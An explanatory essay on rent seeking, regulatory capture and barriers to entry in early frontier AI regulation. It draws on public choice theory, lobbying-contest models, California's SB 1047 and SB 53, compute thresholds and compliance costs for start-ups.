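# Rent seeking and barriers to entry in the early regulation of frontier AI

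## What do rent seeking, regulatory capture and barriers to entry mean?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and government controls that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that make them. A new rule protects some people and costs others money, so both groups have reason to lobby over its wording. Public choice economists, who study voters, politicians and officials with the same tools they use for buyers and sellers, have argued since the 1960s that established firms often do well out of such contests, while firms trying to enter the market tend to do badly. Many people who study AI policy worry instead that companies will use their influence to keep the rules weak.

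Suppose a legislature requires an independent safety audit of every large AI model before its release, and each audit costs $10 million and takes three months (the figures are invented). The public benefits if the audits catch dangerous models, and auditing firms gain a new market. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue spends 0.05 percent of it on an audit and already employs people who can handle the paperwork. A start-up that has raised $50 million spends a fifth of its money and then waits three months with nothing to sell. If the start-up gives up, its potential customers lose a product, and the established developer has one fewer competitor, even if it objected to the fee.

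The fee and the wait are a barrier to entry, which is a cost or delay that burdens a new firm (an entrant) more than established firms (incumbents). The audit can still be a good idea. If one careless release could kill people, preventing it may justify losing a start-up.

### Which developers a rule covers

Who pays for the audit depends on what "large" means. Lawmakers usually mean frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives two main reasons for starting with them. Dangerous new capabilities will probably appear at the frontier first, and there are few enough firms there for a government to follow without greatly expanding its staff and skills. The frontier moves quickly, though, and Ball estimates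 that a capability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much in twelve months.

A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and is typically set at 10^26. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, just over 10^26. The threshold is easy to apply because developers can calculate this before training starts. Ball objects that, as the frontier advances, a fixed threshold reaches smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A threshold can also miss models it was meant to cover. Many thresholds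 set before reasoning models arrived would not have caught them, because these models owe much of their ability to a further round of training after the main one.

An entity-based threshold depends on a feature of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. Ball prefers to regulate the company because companies change more slowly than models and because a regulator can then examine everything a firm builds, including models for internal use only. However, revenue is only loosely related to danger, so a revenue test would miss a small laboratory with a hazardous model but cover a rich company with a harmless one.

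### Rent, and what it costs to seek it

Economists use "rent" to mean what producers receive above the minimum for which they would have been willing to produce, as Econlib's short biography *Gordon Tullock* explains. In debates about regulation, the word has the narrower meaning of income that a firm earns above what it would earn under competition because of a government decision. If the audit rule keeps the start-up out and the established developer can therefore charge more, the extra income is rent, but what the developer earns by having a better model is not. Rent seeking means spending resources to obtain or keep rent through politics instead of by producing something of value.

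The idea of rent seeking came from a puzzle in Tullock (1967), *The Welfare Costs of Monopolies, Tariffs, and Theft*. Economists deplored practices such as monopoly but kept finding that they cost society very little. Two estimates put the cost of monopoly in the United States at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national output. The usual method counted only the purchases that people gave up because the price was too high. Economists treated the extra money that buyers paid on the remaining sales as a transfer to the monopolist, not a loss to society as a whole.

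Tullock argued that firms spend money to win the transfer. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) gives the example of a firm that can get rid of its competitors by spending $99, and would then make a monopoly profit of $100 before that expense. After it does so, its accounts show a profit of only $1, and anyone who measures monopoly by profits concludes that there is little to worry about. If the $99 went on lobbying, that much work went into transferring money rather than producing anything. Tullock compared this with theft, where the stolen $100 still exists but the thief's time and the victim's locks are wasted. The money that opponents spend on fighting a monopoly is likewise part of its cost.

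*The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (Krueger, 1974) introduced the term "rent seeking" and worked out how large the loss from it could be. Its main case was import licences. When a government caps imports, a licence holder can buy at the world price and sell at a higher price at home, so people compete for licences. Where officials hand them out in proportion to factory capacity, a firm can profit from building capacity it doesn't need. In other systems, applicants travel to the capital, pay bribes or hire officials' relatives.

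In Krueger's model, people go on joining the hunt until the average income of everyone in it, successful or not, falls to the ordinary wage. If V is the total income from the licensed trade, T the number of workers the trade needs, S the number of people who merely seek licences and w the wage elsewhere, then

w = V / (T + S), and so the total rent, V − wT, equals wS.

Suppose the trade needs 10 workers and brings in $2,000 a day, while workers elsewhere earn $100 a day. Ten workers at ordinary pay cost $1,000, which leaves a rent of $1,000. If S newcomers join, average earnings in the trade fall to 2,000 / (10 + S), so people keep arriving until that equals $100, which happens when S is 10. The country imports no more than before, but it loses ten people's work, worth $1,000 a day. This loss equals the rent and adds to whatever harm the cap itself does.

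Krueger estimated that rents equalled 7.3 percent of national income in India in 1964, and that rents from import licences equalled about 15 percent of national product in Turkey in 1968. These figures measure what the rents were worth. David R. Henderson, the editor of an economics encyclopedia, points out that Krueger did not estimate how much of that value people used up competing for the rents, and that Tullock tentatively thought in 1993 that spending on rent seeking in democracies was not very large. If firms spend $20 million to win a rule worth $1 billion to them, the lobbying is a minor waste, and most of the damage, if there is any, comes from the rule.

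### Why an industry might want regulation

Before the 1970s, many economists saw regulation as a remedy for market failure. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. An industry can ask the state for cash, limits on new rivals, measures against substitute products or fixed prices. Cash would attract new firms that would take a share of it, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

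Stigler also tried to test the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, he found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over long distances, because trucks threatened them less on those routes.

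Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, repeat an objection to that last result: a legislature that cared only about safety might have set much the same limits, because railroads run longer distances in thinly populated states and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. They add that Stigler's "as a rule" fits badly with later events, because the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade and passed environmental laws that industry had fought. Later economists softened the claim. In Sam Peltzman's 1976 version, a regulator looks for the outcome that wins the most support from all the interested groups, including consumers.

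Stigler thought that big firms don't get everything they want from regulation. Under the US oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received the largest quotas relative to their size, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. A rule can also be a barrier to entry without banning newcomers. Carrigan and Coglianese give the example of a grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a new requirement and so raises newcomers' relative costs.

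### Who organises and who does not

The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why voters often fail to reject such favours, even though the losers outnumber the winners. If the audit rule costs 100 million AI users $2 a year each, and four established developers gain $50 million each, both sides have $200 million at stake. No user will read the bill to save $2, but each developer can pay for a team of lobbyists and come out ahead, even if the other three do nothing.

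Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, explains that each member of a group of ten equal members gets a tenth of the benefit of its own effort, while each member of a group of a million gets a millionth. Large groups do organise when they can offer members something that outsiders cannot have. A trade union can make membership a condition of employment, and a medical association can provide journals and referrals. Olson observes that people who would profit from entering a closed industry almost never have such benefits to offer. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours market solutions, applies this to AI and describes entrepreneurs who have yet to enter the market as an unorganised group with little voice. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, which defends general law against rules for particular technologies, also expects the largest technology companies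 to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

This is probably the strongest part of the public-choice case, because it doesn't depend on bad faith. But it leaves out venture capital firms. A firm with shares in dozens of young companies has a large stake in how the law treats entrants, and it can afford lobbyists.

Organised interests do even better with a respectable ally. Yandle (1983) described this kind of coalition in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, written when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In an earlier government job reviewing proposed regulations, he had been surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. He explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally,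 want them because they shut down the competition. In the R Street Institute's version for AI, safety advocates are the Baptists, many of them sincere, and incumbent developers are the bootleggers, who gain from raising their rivals' costs. The fact that somebody profits from a safety rule does not show that the danger is imaginary.

### When influence becomes capture

Commentators on AI mostly use "regulatory capture" for Stigler's case, in which incumbents support strict rules to keep others out. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition from more recent social science, in which capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers leads to a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. The influence can be direct, through lobbying, donations, jobs for former officials or control of the information that officials see, or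 indirect, through universities, think tanks and the press.

Regulatory capture requires both industry influence and a result that harms the public interest. If developers help write an audit rule and the audits catch dangerous models at a reasonable cost, the developers have had plenty of influence, but this isn't capture. Regulators need technical knowledge that is mostly held inside the companies, and Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable. If legislators require an audit for the wrong hazard without any prompting from industry, the law is bad, but this isn't capture either. It would be capture if incumbents persuaded the legislature to accept only auditors who already worked for them, with no gain in safety. It would also be capture if they persuaded it to drop a worthwhile audit. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried about weak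 or missing rules than about strict ones.

The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what AI regulation is for, and therefore about which outcomes harm the public. Wei and colleagues decline to settle that disagreement. They also cite companies whose accusations of capture seem to suit their own business, including Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups.

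### Political focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone without having agreed on a place. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an option a focal point. People who cannot confer choose it because it stands out and each expects the others to notice it too.

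A political focal point is a rule, threshold or agency on which many groups' lobbying converges because it is the visible place where decisions are made. The phrase is a descriptive label and only partly resembles Schelling's idea, in which strangers want to find each other. An incumbent, a start-up investor and a safety group may want opposite things and would prefer that the others didn't lobby at all. Their lobbying still converges because once a bill sets the threshold for audits at 10^26 operations, anyone who wants to change who pays has to argue about that number.

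## Why would an early AI rule or agency attract so much lobbying?

In 2024 California's legislature debated a bill that gave lobbyists two things to try to influence, a threshold for which models it covered and a new state office. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Its July 2024 text created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Government Operations Agency. Developers would have sent the division a yearly certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury, and the division would have published summaries of the certificates. It could also have charged fees and, from 2027, changed the compute threshold by regulation. Legislators removed the division from the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill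 in September.

While the bill was pending, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who later argued for regulating companies instead of models, asked how the division's staff would spend their time. His essay *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the most detailed account of how a narrow AI agency might become a tool for groups that have nothing to do with AI safety.

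### The Frontier Model Division scenario

Ball assumes that over ten to twenty years AI will threaten the income of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to pressure from such groups or from politicians who depend on them.

The division's job is to guard against catastrophes such as AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks. If those became common, Ball expects the FBI and the state attorney general would take over much of the response. If they stay rare, the staff mostly file paperwork, because the division has no power to approve or reject a model. Either way, a young agency has spare time and must still justify its budget.

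Then parents start teaching their children at home with AI, or move them to cheap private schools that use it. Public schools lose pupils and some close. The teachers' unions, which are among the strongest political forces in California, turn to legislators for help. The division has no authority over education, but it has the state's experts on frontier models. Ball expects large general-purpose models to beat models built for a single task, so the AI tutors would probably run on the same models the division oversees. Legislators and unions therefore ask the division whether the tutors are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens if a child asks how to make a bomb.

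The division can't ban AI tutors, but it can re-examine the safety certificates. The bill asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk of a catastrophe. Experts disagree about what good safety practice is, so an official who wants to find a certificate inadequate often can. The division sends a stern letter, then demands internal records, and perhaps sues. In the next session, grateful legislators give the division more staff and wider powers, all without anyone taking a bribe or breaking a rule.

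Ball thought the division's power over fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on additional data, would make the expansion easier. In the version of the bill he read, the division could lower the compute threshold for these models, with no minimum cost. He saw nothing to stop it from setting a separate threshold for each industry, low enough to cover almost any product for schools or law firms.

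Ordinary amendments limited this power somewhat, narrowing the gap that worried Ball before anyone could exploit it. The July text fixed the fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations until 2027, after which the division would have needed a formal regulation to change it. For newly trained models, the law firm Foley & Lardner advised businesses to watch the $100 million cost figure, because the statute fixed it and the division could not change it. In a later version, the California Legislature gave the power over thresholds to the Government Operations Agency and added a $10 million cost test for fine-tuned models.

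A reader who shared Ball's fears drew the opposite conclusion in a comment below the essay. The reader argued that if a scandal broke out over AI in schools and no agency existed, politicians would write a new law in the middle of the panic, under pressure from the same groups, and it would probably be broader than SB 1047. Ball was comparing the division with having no AI regulator, while the reader was comparing it with the regulator that California would create after a scandal.

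### A legal chokepoint

In 2025 Ball extended the argument to any central regulator of frontier AI. Because a general-purpose technology competes with many occupations, its regulator will hear from many groups besides the companies it oversees, including schools and universities, healthcare, finance, law, the media and other white-collar services. If one office can slow or reshape the models that threaten all of these groups, it becomes what Ball calls a "legal chokepoint", where each group can ask for rules that delay AI development or make AI products less useful. One such rule would require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. The review might protect patients or clients, but it would also preserve paid work for the reviewers. Ball cites a Nevada bill with a provision of this kind.

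AI companies are mostly the targets in this account. Ball accepts that regulated firms often shape their own rules, frequently just through routine contact with officials who rely on their expertise. But he thinks that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. He has since joined OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team, as he announced on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The job is relevant when weighing his view of the industry, although he published the argument before he took it.

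Ball's deeper objection is that weighing teachers' jobs against cheaper tutoring is a political judgement, which he wants elected legislators to make openly instead of passing it to a supposedly technical office. He also concedes that interest groups will lobby over AI under any system, including his preferred one of competing private regulators. Legislators can protect a profession without any AI agency, as the Nevada bill suggests, so a central regulator makes things worse only if it makes such protection more valuable or easier to obtain.

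### How much would the rival groups spend?

Gordon Tullock, who first described the cost of rent seeking, proposed a simple model of such contests in 1980. It works like a lottery in which the tickets are lobbying money. Each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of everything that the contestants spend, and losers don't get their money back. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, work through the algebra. If the prize is worth V, contestant i spends e and all contestants together spend E, then contestant i can expect to gain

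(e / E) × V − e.

Each extra dollar improves the odds a little. The contestant stops spending when one more dollar would add exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

V × (E − e) / E² = 1.

If n contestants value the prize equally, they all spend the same amount, so E = n × e. Putting that into the condition gives

e = V(n − 1)/n² for each contestant, and E = V(n − 1)/n for all of them together.

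As more groups compete for a regulatory decision, lobbying uses up more of what the decision is worth. Suppose a decision is worth $1 billion to whoever wins it. Two contestants spend $250 million each, or $500 million in total. Each has an even chance of winning, which is worth $500 million, so each expects to gain $250 million after lobbying costs. Ten contestants spend only $90 million each, but their total is $900 million, and each expects to gain just $10 million. If Ball is right that a frontier AI regulator would attract half a dozen professions as well as the developers, that is a reason to expect more waste.

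Contestants rarely have equal stakes. Suppose a large developer would gain $900 million if a threshold were set one way, and a group of small companies would gain $100 million if it were set the other way. With two unequal stakes, total spending is

E = V₁V₂ / (V₁ + V₂) = (900 × 100) / 1,000 = $90 million,

and the sides spend in proportion to their stakes. The developer therefore spends $81 million, the small companies spend $9 million, and the developer wins 90 percent of the time. If both sides had $500 million at stake instead, they would spend $125 million each. A small lobbying bill can thus be a sign that one side is so far ahead that neither has much reason to spend more.

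Groups with still smaller stakes may not lobby at all. In *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026) show that in a contest of any size where everyone pays the same price for influence, a contestant stays out when its stake is no larger than what the others already spend. In the example, a start-up with $80 million at stake would stay out because the other two are spending $90 million between them. A start-up with $150 million at stake would also stay out if it had to pay twice as much as the others for the same influence, because its stake would count as only $75 million.

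A firm that nobody has founded yet spends nothing on lobbying simply because it has no money or staff, and its future founders may not know that they will start it. It could have more to gain than anyone else in the contest and still have no effect on the result. Start-up investors can lobby for some future firms, but they will spend according to what they themselves expect to earn.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Every contestant knows what the others stand to gain, all of them choose their spending at the same time, and each cares only about its average profit. One winner takes the whole prize, whereas legislation usually ends in compromise. The results also assume that the winner is chosen by lottery. If the highest spender always won, two contestants with equal stakes would together spend the entire $1 billion on average. With stakes of $900 million and $100 million, the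 developer would spend $50 million on average and win about 94 percent of the time. The larger side still has the advantage under this rule, but the amounts spent are different.

Hillman and Long give two of Tullock's reasons why real lobbying costs far less than the theory implies. First, most lobbying in rich democracies seeks a benefit for a whole group, so members are tempted to let others pay. In one version of the model, only the member with the most to gain contributes. Second, politicians have to hide their favours from voters. Tullock's example was a city that keeps bus drivers busy on nearly empty routes because voters would object if it paid them to stay at home. This disguise discourages some rent seeking but makes each favour more wasteful. It also makes the theory hard to test, because outsiders seldom see what the contestants spend, and the winners tend to attribute their success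 to merit.

### Why official discretion raises the prize

In the lottery model, spending rises in proportion to the prize, and much of the prize depends on how much the law leaves officials to decide. If a threshold is worth $1 billion to each of two rivals and an official can set it freely, they spend $500 million between them fighting over it. If the statute already settles nine-tenths of what they care about, the official's remaining decision is worth $100 million, and they spend $50 million. Duration also matters, because a ruling that brings in $100 million a year is worth much more if it will stand for ten years than if the legislature will rewrite it next spring.

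The number of people lobbyists must persuade also matters. Hillman and Long observe that rent seeking is harder where lobbyists must win over a committee of politicians than where one ruler decides. An agency head is not an autocrat, but a lobbyist may find it easier to win over a few officials than a majority in two chambers. A detailed statute, however, moves the lobbying to the period before the vote and makes any mistake in the text harder to correct.

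More lobbying does not necessarily produce worse policy. The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1980s that competition between pressure groups favours less wasteful ways of transferring money. A policy that costs the losers much more than it gives the winners provokes strong resistance, so the winners do better to ask for one that costs the losers less. On this view, teachers, developers, investors and safety groups might keep one another in check. But Becker assumed that every group had found a way to get its members to contribute, which firms that do not yet exist cannot do.

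### Paying to avoid a burden

Companies also give money to politicians to be left alone. Fred McChesney, a professor of law and business, developed this idea in his 1987 paper *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation*. In rent extraction, politicians threaten to impose a burden and then collect money for not imposing it.

McChesney (2002), in *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform*, gives the example of a proposed tax of one dollar on every six-pack of beer. To stop it, brewers would pay anything up to the amount they stood to lose. Revenue from the tax would go to the Treasury, but money paid to prevent it goes into campaign funds, so a bill can be profitable for its sponsors even if it never becomes law. American legislators' slang for such proposals includes "milker bills" and, in Illinois, "fetcher bills", because they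 fetch contributions.

Rich, organised groups are the best targets for politicians who threaten regulation to extract money. McChesney argues that the difficulty that keeps large, scattered groups from lobbying also protects them from extraction, because nobody can collect the money to buy off a threat. Gun owners are scattered too, but the National Rifle Association collects their money and can bargain with politicians for them. Frontier developers are good targets because they are few, wealthy and easy to find. An agency that can tighten a threshold would also give the legislators who control its budget a threat they could renew every year. A company that doesn't exist yet has no money to extract, but it also can't pay for relief if the threatened rule is adopted.

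The logic behind the claim that politicians make threats to attract contributions is stronger than the evidence for it. McChesney points to 1993, when Bill and Hillary Clinton threatened price controls on health care and the medical industry gave heavily to members of Congress before the plan failed. But the industry would have given just as much if the Clintons had sincerely wanted price controls. McChesney also cites statistical studies which found that bills can have effects even when their sponsors withdraw them. These studies show that threats are costly, but not why the sponsors made them. Similarly, an AI developer's donation would not show whether the company wanted a favour, feared a penalty or simply agreed with the candidate.

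### How early choices become defaults

Influencing the first rule in a field is worth more if later lawmakers copy it, and in frontier AI they have done so repeatedly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's SB 1047 used the same threshold (Orrick, 2024). The federal government later rescinded the order, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. But in September 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which again defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

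The dollar thresholds changed more. SB 1047 used the cost of training a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to add a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. After opponents objected, the threshold for the law's main duties rose to $500 million. Legislators may have kept the 10^26 threshold because it was sensible or because everyone already knew it. There was also less reason to fight over it once the revenue threshold protected smaller companies.

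SB 53's wording has spread to other legislation. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls its transparency provisions "substantially identical" to those in the New York and Illinois laws. He adds that the Great American AI Act, a federal proposal still in discussion draft in mid-2026, takes some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from SB 53.

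This is evidence only that the texts are related, not that a company wrote the original words or that the words favour established firms. Copying has innocent explanations, because a tested text saves drafters work and spares developers from preparing different documents for every state. But it also makes the first text more important to influence. A group that won a useful phrase in California may have won it in Albany, Springfield and Washington as well, without further lobbying. Safety campaigners can benefit as much as companies can, and advocacy groups sponsored SB 53.

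### How much of the argument has come true?

Many groups took positions on the California bills. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, technology companies and labor organizations supported it, and the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations opposed it. SB 53 divided groups in a similar way, with Anthropic among its supporters. This fits the idea of a political focal point, although most important bills attract lobbyists. Showing that early AI rules attract unusually heavy lobbying would require comparing them with bills of similar importance in other fields.

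Regulatory discretion drew opposition in California, and legislators reduced it. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the Assembly committee, legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns and instead told the state's Department of Technology to send them recommendations each year. Elected members therefore keep the decision, much as Ball wanted. In his scenario, legislators give a regulator more and more power, whereas here they took some away. This is only one case, however, and the power they removed existed only in a draft bill, with no agency staff or budget yet behind it.

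The federal draft would let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of developers' safety documents, and would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI office, write rules for auditors and license them. Bullock regards this discretion as one of the draft's main strengths. In Illinois, developers will pay their own auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write rules about conflicts of interest, so he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. He also says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complied with California's law by publishing only a cursory account of its safety practices. The draft would let Commerce reject such a document, but a teachers' union or a large developer could try to get Commerce to use the same power for its benefit.

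Ball's picture of an idle agency now looks wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, which would have given a Frontier Model Division plenty to do. Ball was more accurate in expecting other agencies to step in when a danger looked real. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that forced Anthropic to withdraw a related model, Fable 5, from the public. Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime, and it arose without a dedicated licensing agency. The episode also supports a reader's warning to Ball that governments without a prepared system would improvise one.

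The central part of the scenario remains conjecture. California never created the AI safety office, so nobody has seen a threatened profession persuade it to use its paperwork against a competing product, or legislators reward it for doing so. The lobbying itself is plausible. Ball cites research on how bar regulators dealt with new technology for routine legal services, and on how local governments regulated the sharing economy, as evidence that interest groups lobby against technologies that compete with them. But those regulators already had authority over the trade in question. The Frontier Model Division would have had to stretch a mandate about mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks to cover homework, and a developer could have challenged that in court.

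## How can rules for frontier AI make it harder to enter the market?

A safety rule can keep new firms out even if no company lobbied for it. In the example of the $10 million audit, the barriers were a fixed cost and a delay, but uncertainty, liability and technical standards can have the same effect.

### Fixed costs and delay

Suppose a law makes every frontier developer spend $5 million a year on safety staff, audits and reports. That is 25 percent of revenue for a firm with $20 million in revenue and 0.025 percent for one with $20 billion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same lesson from studies of European privacy law and calls uniform duties regressive, like a tax that takes a larger share of income from the poor.

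These percentages probably overstate the problem for AI. A large developer releases more models and so has more to audit, though even a $100 million bill would be only 0.5 percent of its revenue. More importantly, AI start-ups often cover their expenses with investors' money. A firm with $20 million in revenue and $1 billion in the bank can pay $5 million a year much more easily than an ordinary business with the same revenue.

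Delay can cost more than paperwork. If a start-up spends $8 million a month on salaries and computing, a three-month wait for official review costs it $24 million, nearly five times the yearly duty. An incumbent also waits, but it keeps selling its existing models. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger oversight of AI companies, points out that the US Food and Drug Administration gets much of its power over drug companies from controlling their access to the market.

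A model also loses value while its release is delayed. If Ball is right that a capability costs a tenth as much after twelve months, and the price falls at a steady rate, the price drops by 44 percent in three months. Incumbents lose money too, and the developer with the best unreleased model may lose the most in dollars. Not every large company would therefore want a delay, even if it could outlast its smaller rivals.

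### Uncertainty and liability

A vague rule can keep a start-up out of the market, even if the regulator would have approved its model, because investors don't know that in advance. Suppose investors can pay $50 million for a stake that they expect to be worth $60 million. If they see a one-in-five chance that the regulator will block the model and leave the stake worthless, its expected value falls to $48 million and they decline. They would still have invested under a rule that was certain to cost them $5 million. An incumbent can pay for a new model out of revenue, so it doesn't have to persuade outside investors.

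Compute thresholds are less precise than they look. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several questions about what to count. If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, the law would have to say whether the first model's computation counts. It would also have to say whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If states answer these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state but not in another. A small firm near the threshold might need expensive legal advice just to find out whether it has any duties.

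A clear statute can also reduce uncertainty. Investors may prefer known rules to improvised restrictions like those the Commerce Department imposed in June 2026.

Liability alone favours start-ups over large developers, because a start-up may go bankrupt before it has paid for all the damage it causes. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. A large developer that can pay the full amount has an expected loss of $10 million a year. A start-up with $50 million can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year, and most of the victims' losses would go unpaid.

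The advantage reverses if the law requires developers to carry insurance or prove they can pay for an accident. To break even, an insurer would have to charge the start-up at least $10 million a year, a fifth of everything it has. Large customers could create the same barrier without a law by refusing to buy from uninsured suppliers. But there is a good reason for such a requirement, because a developer that can't pay for an accident has less incentive to prevent one.

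### When an incumbent gains from a rule that also burdens it

Technical standards often start from what leading companies already do. If a standard requires a particular testing method and a 24-hour security team, an incumbent that has both pays almost nothing extra. An entrant has to build them, even if its smaller model would be equally safe without them. Salop and Scheffman (1983) noted in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a mandatory product standard could exclude competitors at almost no cost to a dominant firm. However, a standard based on existing practice is known to be workable, and publishing it gives newcomers knowledge they would otherwise have to acquire themselves.

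Salop and Scheffman also worked out when a dominant firm gains from a measure that raises its own costs. In their model, the dominant firm competes with a "fringe" of small firms that take the market price as given. When the small firms' costs rise, they sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does.

To see how far the price rises, hold the dominant firm's output constant. Let d be the number of units that customers stop buying when the price goes up by a dollar, and s the number of extra units that small firms supply when their price net of the new cost goes up by a dollar. If the rule adds c to the small firms' cost per unit and the price rises by p, their output changes by s(p − c), which must match the change in purchases, −dp. Solving for p gives

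p = c × s / (s + d).

The dominant firm gains if the price increase, p, is larger than the increase in its average cost. Suppose a rule adds $2 to the small firms' cost per unit and $0.50 to the dominant firm's. Suppose also that a $1 change in price changes the amount small firms supply by 6 units (s) and the amount customers buy by 2 units (d). The price rises by 2 × 6/8 = $1.50, so the dominant firm makes an extra dollar on every unit. Customers pay more, and the small firms sell three fewer units. If customers are more sensitive to price and d is 18, the price rises by only $0.50, which just covers the dominant firm's added cost. The dominant firm therefore gains less from a rule when its customers can easily switch to a product that the rule doesn't apply to.

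Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs would be more attractive than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, and it works even if the rivals stay in business.

A yearly audit, by contrast, is a fixed cost, which doesn't grow with each unit sold. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that raising every firm's fixed costs can still benefit an incumbent if it pushes out a competitor. Suppose two firms each earn $400 million before fixed costs of $300 million, and one firm alone would earn $900 million. A rule that adds $100 million to each firm's fixed costs leaves both with no profit. If one of them quits, the other's profit rises from $100 million before the rule to $500 million. The remaining firm would gain even if the rule had raised its own fixed costs by $400 million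 and its rival's by only $100 million.

This result depends on the rival being the one to leave. Hviid and Olczak argue that a firm which deliberately raises everyone's costs shows its rivals that it plans to stay, but a well-funded start-up might stay too. The gain also shrinks when there are more competitors. In a standard model where firms choose how much to produce, with the same demand, going from six firms to five raises each remaining firm's earnings before fixed costs by only about $27 million. Research cited by the R Street Institute describes five or six companies taking turns leading in AI, with about ten more close behind. An incumbent would gain much only from a rule that stopped many of these competitors.

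### How a fixed threshold reaches smaller firms

A compute threshold spares every developer that trains below it, but training becomes cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million now and its cost falls at the same pace, in five years it will cost

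$100 million / 1.49^5 = about $14 million.

With Epoch AI's range of 36 to 66 percent for the yearly gain, the cost would be about $8 million to $21 million. At that cost, a threshold that only the largest companies can reach today could apply to a small start-up.

The starting figure of $100 million is somewhat low. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate training costs by multiplying the hours of chip time a run needs by the rental price. With their assumptions for Nvidia's H800 chip, 10^26 operations would take roughly 80 to 190 million chip-hours and cost between $120 million and $560 million.

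Renting chips has also become more expensive for entrants. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October 2026 that rents had risen since January by 35 percent for Nvidia's H100 chip and 160 percent for its H200, citing figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A start-up that rents its chips may pay more for a given training run than it would have a year ago, even though each new generation of chips is better value to buy.

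A fixed threshold will cover many more models over time, according to two forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) listed xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first known model above 10^26 operations. It projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with scenarios for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028 and warned of excessive burdens on a growing number of developers. But one company can release many models, so these figures don't show how many small firms the threshold would cover.

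Better training methods have the opposite effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites several estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three or four each year. At a factor of three, a start-up could use about 10^25 operations in two years' time to match a model trained with 10^26 today, which would keep it well below the threshold. It would cross the threshold only if it trained a stronger model.

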